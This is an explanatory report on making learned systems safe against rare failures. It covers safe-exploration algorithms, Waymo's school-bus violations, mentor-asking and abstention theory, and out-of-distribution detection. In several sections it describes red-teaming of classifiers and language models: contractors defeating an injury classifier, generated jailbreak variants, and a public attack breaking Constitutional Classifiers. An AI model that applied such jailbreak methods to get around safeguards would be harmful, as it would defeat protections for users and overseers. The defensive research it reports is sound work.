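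Finding failures is useful for training only if fixing them prevents others. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in 2022 with a classifier that blocked story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors wrote passages to get past the classifier, and the researchers added the successful ones to its training data. The average time contractors needed to find a new failure then rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a tool that suggested edits. Performance on ordinary text didn't suffer. The training helped, but contractors using the tool could still beat the classifier in about half an hour, so it was far from reliable enough for uses where a failure would be catastrophic.

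Language models now do much of the search for failures. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to simulate the users and tools that the tested model interacts with, and a third model to judge the results. In the first trial, Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 written scenarios. Automation allows many more attempts, but people still choose most of the starting scenarios.

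### Learning danger in simulation

Zhang and colleagues' method, CARL, lets an agent cause catastrophes in varied simulated worlds so that it behaves cautiously in a new one. An ensemble of networks learns to predict what each action will do and whether it will end in catastrophe. In a new environment, the agent considers many sequences of actions and gives each sequence A the score

R(A) − λg(A),

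where R(A) is the predicted reward and g(A) is the predicted danger. To calculate g(A), the agent finds the share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step and adds up the shares. Suppose a tight turn would earn 10 points, but two of five networks predict a collision at one step. With λ = 50, the tight turn scores 10 − 50 × 0.4 = −10, so the agent prefers a slow, wide turn worth 7 points on which no network predicts a collision. It retrains the networks on what happens, and as their predictions improve, it needs less caution.

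In one experiment, a simulated car had to turn right at a corner without touching the edge of the road. Training used car widths from 0.05 to 0.1, and each method then had to adapt to widths of up to 0.2. Only CARL made the turn at the greatest width. Its car drove slowly and swung wide, and sometimes backed up before finishing.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version based on CVaR, which scored each sequence by the worst half of its predicted rewards, without separately estimating danger. On a simulated running robot with a disabled front foot, this version earned a reward of about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for an agent that adapted without any special caution. The version that predicted catastrophes earned about 1,400 and fell on its head least often. In this task, pessimism about reward was therefore worse than no pessimism, but learning to recognise catastrophes helped.

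CARL reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them. When the poles were about twice as long as any the agents had practised balancing, or longer, nearly every method failed on every attempt, and CARL only delayed the failure. The "real" environments were also simulations. A real robot could meet a danger that its simulator left out, and its networks might then all predict no danger.

Newer simulators can produce a wider range of situations. In February 2026, Waymo described one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. It can create scenes that the company's cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, but someone still has to think of each kind of scene or sample enough scenes to come across it.

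### Pessimism while exploring

Some learning has to happen in the real environment. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tried to limit the damage by having an agent overestimate danger while it learns. Their *safety critic* is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a catastrophic failure. Training raises this estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the record, so untried actions look more dangerous than the data alone would suggest.

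Like the blocking classifier in the lava worlds, the critic vetoes actions. If the estimated danger of an action exceeds a threshold, the agent draws another, up to 100 times, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

(1 − γ) × (χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the highest failure rate per episode that the engineers will accept. With χ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0008 when 2% of recent episodes failed and 0.0004 when 6% did. The agent thus becomes more careful as it approaches the limit.

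In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches to safe exploration. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each update to the policy:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is how much the critic overestimates danger on average, δ limits how far one update can change the policy, and ε is the largest effect that the new policy's choice of action has on the chance of failure in any situation. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound's last term alone exceeds 1 once ε is above about 0.0007, which makes the bound vacuous unless the overestimate offsets it.

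Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent whose only signal is whether it failed must fail a few times to learn. Even a few falls down the stairs would be too many, so their approach suits failures that are harmful but tolerable, such as a robot damaging itself.

*SafeVLA* (2025) applied a similar limit on expected harm to larger models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. It reported 84% less harm from safety violations than the best earlier method, again in simulation.

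### Turning one failure into many

Developers can use an observed failure to generate others like it. Alwin Peng and colleagues tested this in 2024 on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a language model's refusals. They had a language model write many variants of a few successful jailbreaks, then trained a classifier to block them. With just one observed example of each jailbreak strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of further attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that differed more from the observed ones, the factor was over 15.

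The generated variants determine which later failures count as similar. The robot's engineers could simulate thousands of variants of one fall, with different lighting, door positions and people on the stairs. But if a delay in the brakes caused the fall, those variants might not address it. The method also requires someone to notice the first failure and survive it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses written rules about permitted and forbidden content to generate training examples before an attack occurs. In an estimated 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that extracted detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions from an early version. The final version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests, but added 24% to the cost of running the model. When Anthropic opened a later version to public attack, one participant found such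 a jailbreak.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis show how hard it can be to learn from a few failures in public use. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus while it flashes its red lights to let children on or off. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a file from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes an incident in Atlanta, Georgia, on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it and along its left side, passing near children who were getting off. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents before.

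In December 2025, Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why some of its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed new software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way. The feature predated the update, but the changed predictions made it dangerous, so miles driven with the earlier software were poor evidence of how it would now behave.

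Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in these incidents. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions, so a comparison based only on crashes would not have revealed the problem. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations in Austin, the Texas city with the most reports.

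On 20 November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, told Waymo in a letter that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said on 5 November that it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that can't explain another violation on 1 December, which the district described in a Reuters report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The district also said that Waymo had refused to stop operating around schools. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January.

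These failures were rare relative to the number of school buses the cars encountered. Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If there were 3,000 encounters and two violations a week, one encounter in 1,500 would involve a violation. A test of 100 encounters would then have about a 94% chance of including no violations.

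At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Fixing how the software trades off blocking a bus against waiting for it would not prevent this mistake.

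Waymo also tried to collect examples without waiting for more violations. The company says it worked with the district to gather data on buses' light patterns in various conditions, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. But Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another violation on 25 March. Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

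Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. At Austin's autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would be enough to reject that rate with 95% confidence. A longer period without citations is therefore good evidence of improvement, if the cars still meet as many buses and the cameras and police still catch violations. But citations don't capture every failure, since the first known case of the software fault did not lead to one.

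## Acting in unfamiliar situations: detecting, asking and abstaining

A learned system can't meet every situation in training, but it can try to recognise unfamiliar ones and then ask for help, wait or do nothing. This approach has support from both theory and experiment, although asking a human for help did not stop the Waymo car in Austin from passing a school bus.

### The argument for caution

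Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, sets out a research programme based on this idea. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No training can cover every situation that a system will meet in an open environment.
2. In some new situations, the record fits several actions and doesn't show which is right.
3. People can't supervise every action of every system.
4. Therefore a system should detect when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and then act cautiously.

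*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) also accepts the first premise, because the real world is open-ended. One objection is that varied enough training leaves few situations truly new. This is a good argument about average performance but a weaker one about disasters. Plaut adds that the world keeps changing, so a system may meet situations that were impossible when it was trained.

The vase illustrates the second premise, and Plaut uses a similar example of a coffee-making robot. Pretraining may be enough to handle the vase, but the delivery robot can't learn from it whether a box on the landing is rubbish or somebody's belongings.

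Plaut supports the third premise by arguing that the number of systems is growing and that people are often too slow to check an action before it happens. He replies to the suggestion of using a second AI system as the checker by saying that it might misgeneralise too. A second system could still help, because two systems that fail in different situations can catch some of each other's mistakes. But testing each system separately can't show that their failures are independent, as with the robot's stair sensor and gate.

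The conclusion assumes that a cautious option exists. Standing still is usually safe for a delivery robot, but not in front of a fire exit during an alarm, and a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation. Plaut accepts that some situations require taking a risk, but he wants the system to let a supervisor decide whether to take it.

Another objection is that a system with bad aims would hide its uncertainty. Plaut agrees, but he wants caution to be part of training, so that a system remains unsure of its exact objective and has a reason to ask about it. He says he is not proposing a way to catch systems with bad aims after release.

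He also excludes several kinds of failure, including harm from interactions between agents that each behave safely alone, most privacy problems, and failures that occurred in training but that developers missed or accepted. The last exclusion matters a great deal for rare failures. Policy B, for example, causes a fall once in 100,000 trips in the building where it trained, and a detector of unfamiliar situations may not flag the trip with the fall as unusual.

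### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues worked out how much an agent can achieve by asking a mentor for help. In their theory, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step. They define *regret* as the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.999 and the agent with 0.995, the regret is 0.004. The agent learns only what the mentor would do in the situations where it asks.

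If an agent asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe and local generalisation holds.

To see why, suppose that each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a coin toss has decided which. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It will guess wrong on about 450,000 steps, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

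Ten thousand well-placed questions would solve this particular problem. But if questions become rarer over longer runs, the line can always be divided more finely, so that the questions are too few to solve it.

### An algorithm that learns when to ask

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The rules "stop if the obstacle is closer than c metres", with one rule for each value of c, have a VC dimension of 1, because no value of c makes the robot stop for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer. In the example with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, because the answer in one section can't be inferred from the answers in the others.

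A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are random enough not to concentrate on a few points. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, to be finite. That dimension is infinite even for the stopping rules above.

For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
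2. At each step, ask the mentor with a fixed probability p, whatever the situation. Reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. On the other steps, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and find out which action it proposes.
4. Find the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took that same action. If it is farther away than a distance r, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise take the proposed action.

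A stored case supports a proposed action only if the mentor took that same action in it. If the drawn policy proposes pushing through a ceramic pot, only cases in which the mentor pushed through something count, so a case in which the mentor steered round a vase gives no support, however similar the vase is to the pot.

The routine questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm that each mistake can do. By local generalisation, a wrong action that passes the check adds at most L × r to the risk of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues set both p and r through a single number ε, with p = 1/√(εT) and r = ε^(1/k), where k is the dimension of the representation. The number of mistakes is then roughly εT. Choosing ε = T^(−2k/(2k+1)) gives, without constants and logarithms,

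regret ≈ T^(−1/(2k+1)) and questions ≈ T^((4k+1)/(4k+2)).

As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero. The table shows these quantities for a million steps, with L = 1.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a routine question at each step | 10% | 72% |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Largest added risk per mistake | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.5 |
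| Questions | 100,000 | 720,000 |

With one dimension, the agent asks on a tenth of the steps and is almost as safe as its mentor. With ten, it asks on nearly three-quarters of them, and the theorem guarantees only that its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 0.5 lower than the mentor's. Reducing that guaranteed gap to 0.01 would take about 10^42 steps. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent may do much better, but representations of camera images often have hundreds of dimensions.

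The theorem is therefore better evidence for a design than for the safety of any particular machine. It shows that following an ordinary learning algorithm, but asking for help when the nearest relevant case is too far away, can work in principle. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm needs exact distances between situations, which is unrealistic.

### When actions change what comes next

In this first theory, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations. But in a real building, one wrong turn leads the agent to places the mentor would never have entered. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, so an agent that learns only by trying them can't guarantee a good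 result.

Plaut and colleagues extended their result to such environments in the paper with Liévano-Karim. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned by following its own path from the same starting point. They prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense will also earn nearly as much as the mentor, without resets and with infinitely many possible situations. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed finitely many situations, so that an agent could eventually ask about each one.

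The average shortfall per step is roughly T^(−1/(2k+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall after a million steps is about 0.03 for k = 1 and 0.53 for k = 10.

### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has nobody to ask. At each step it can *commit*, following a policy it learned earlier, or *abstain*, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. In the one fully familiar situation, committing earns a positive reward. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. If the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

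Some caution is provably necessary. Suppose the next situation is 2 units from the familiar one with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If losses grow in proportion to distance, an agent that commits on its first step regardless of the situation has an infinite expected loss.

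If every situation is very far from the familiar one, committing might always earn 1 or always be disastrous. The agent can find out which only by committing, so even a cautious agent can't guarantee a good result in both cases.

The algorithm therefore draws a *trusted region* around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that doing so is harmful. The region's radius is ln T, where T is the number of steps, so it is about 14 for a million steps. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, average regret per step approaches zero.

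This agent still makes serious mistakes. With L = 1, one bad decision near the edge of the region could lose about 14 points, the most the agent could earn in 14 steps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, enough further steps can make up for any loss. The result therefore does not cover catastrophes as this report defines them. The robot's engineers would have to identify every situation in which someone might fall down the stairs and exclude it from the trusted region.

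### Detecting unfamiliar situations

All of these algorithms need a way to recognise unfamiliar situations. *Out-of-distribution detection* means deciding, during use, whether a situation is unlike those in the record. Some detectors use the system's output, for example by raising an alarm when no action has a high probability. Others measure how far an input, or the network's representation of it, is from the training data. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is another common signal.

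Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested such detectors on CoinRun levels with a displaced coin. The agent had learned to go right, and it could ask for help from a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. Asking based on any of five measures of uncertainty in the agent's choice of action worked better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.

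The next method tested, Deep-SVDD, learns a compact region that contains the training observations and flags anything outside it. It did better than the five measures, but only about as well as asking at random with a fixed probability at every step.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. The first received the game's images and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and on none when it wasn't. The second received only the original agent's internal representation. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, having learned to ask near ledges instead. The original agent's representation apparently left out the coin, which the agent had never needed to distinguish from the wall in training. Likewise, if a delivery robot's network ignored material, a system that received only that network's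 representation could not use material to decide when to ask.

Plaut summarises a follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Ensembles and Deep-SVDD did not beat asking at the start of randomly chosen levels. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, and in the other, it asked with the same small probability at every step.

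In effect, the second rule makes the agent ask after a long time without success. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, it has a 39% chance of asking during a level it finishes in 50 steps, and a 99% chance of having asked if it is still going after 500. Plaut points out that the rule works because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. It would be little use where pursuing the wrong goal is dangerous, as for a robot that could fall down a stairwell.

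More recent studies also find that the result depends on the kind of change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated moon lander. Corrupted observations and sudden switches between conditions were easy to detect. For changes in how the lander responded to commands, the best detector involved a trade-off between detection performance and the time taken to raise an alarm. A late alarm may come after the last chance to act.

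Training a detector on known disturbances can help, but the detector must then generalise to disturbances it was not trained on. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) examined robot policies that take images and written instructions as input. It scored detectors by the probability that they rate a random unfamiliar case as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In one comparison, a detector scored 0.976 on a kind of disturbance included in its training, but 0.761 when that kind was left out. Another detector's scores varied less across tasks, ranging from 0.943 to 0.978 on tasks it had not trained on.

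Building the detector into the policy may be more promising. *InFeR* (2025) does this for robots that navigate by camera and reports better detection than existing methods, including ones that flag images a separate network reconstructs poorly.

### Uncertainty in language models

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each answer letter a probability. A model is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that answers given a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. Plaut reports that, in tests of 15 models on five sets of questions, models straight from pretraining were well calibrated. Models further trained for conversation (chat models) were not, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated than weaker ones.

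In Plaut's tests, correct answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Such probabilities can be useful even when they are badly calibrated. If a model gives 90% to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one, none of its 80% answers are right, but a threshold of 85% separates right from wrong perfectly. Developers can therefore use the probabilities to decide when a chat model should ask for help, but they have to set the threshold from test results. A threshold that works on one set of questions may fail after a shift, and a multi-step task has no single answer letter whose probability could be compared with a threshold.

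Quitting is a simple form of abstention for agents. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested it with 12 language models on 144 tasks that involve tools such as web browsers. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Plaut gives the average changes in these scores after the researchers added a passage about quitting to the instructions.

| Instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
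|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The longer instruction required an agent to quit whenever it couldn't rule out negative consequences. An agent that obeyed this literally would hardly ever act, so the small loss of helpfulness suggests that the models applied it selectively. Safety improved more in commercial models, by 0.64 on average, though some also lost more helpfulness. Plaut notes that the experiment did not test an instruction that mentions safety but not quitting. The gain may therefore come partly from the reminder to be careful.

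Detecting unfamiliar text can also help a *guard model*, a separate model that checks conversations for harmful behaviour. According to an abstract listed by MATS, an AI safety research programme, adding two such detectors to a guard model raised the share of failures it caught from 39% to 45%. This helped more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

### What caution costs

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose one trip in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those trips and 5% of ordinary ones. If 100 robots each made 25 trips a day, they would send about 127 requests for help a day, of which about 125 would be unnecessary. Answering them all at four minutes each would take one person more than eight hours. If nobody answered and the robots abstained, about 125 people a day would wait for their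 parcels unnecessarily.

Engineers can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar trips. A mentor who gets 50 needless requests for every real one may start approving them without looking. Requests can also arrive all at once, because a power cut or a new kind of door lock makes the building unfamiliar to every robot on the same morning. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy high-stakes systems without at least partial supervision. He expects commercial pressure to lead people to do so anyway, which is one reason he also studies abstention.

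Mentors also make mistakes, and the catastrophe theorems compare the agent only with its mentor. An agent that perfectly copies a reckless mentor therefore has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues say that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better to avoid that application.

An agent can sometimes outperform a poor expert that it learns from. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner had to cross a simulated frozen lake full of holes. Its expert planned the shortest route without allowing for slippery ice and never reached the other side. The learner kept the expert's general route but could depart from it, and it crossed in 98.5% of episodes. Two earlier methods of learning from an expert succeeded in 4% and 28% of episodes. However, falling into a hole only ended the episode, so the learner could learn by trial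 and error where the expert was wrong.

Where mistakes are permanent, a mentor's dangerous errors are much harder to overcome than its inefficient ones. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy that an agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. A mentor for the delivery robot could therefore choose slow routes without doing lasting damage, but mistaking an open stairwell for a corridor could cause permanent damage. The remote assistant's "No" in Austin was a dangerous error, and no independent check on that answer stopped the car from driving on.
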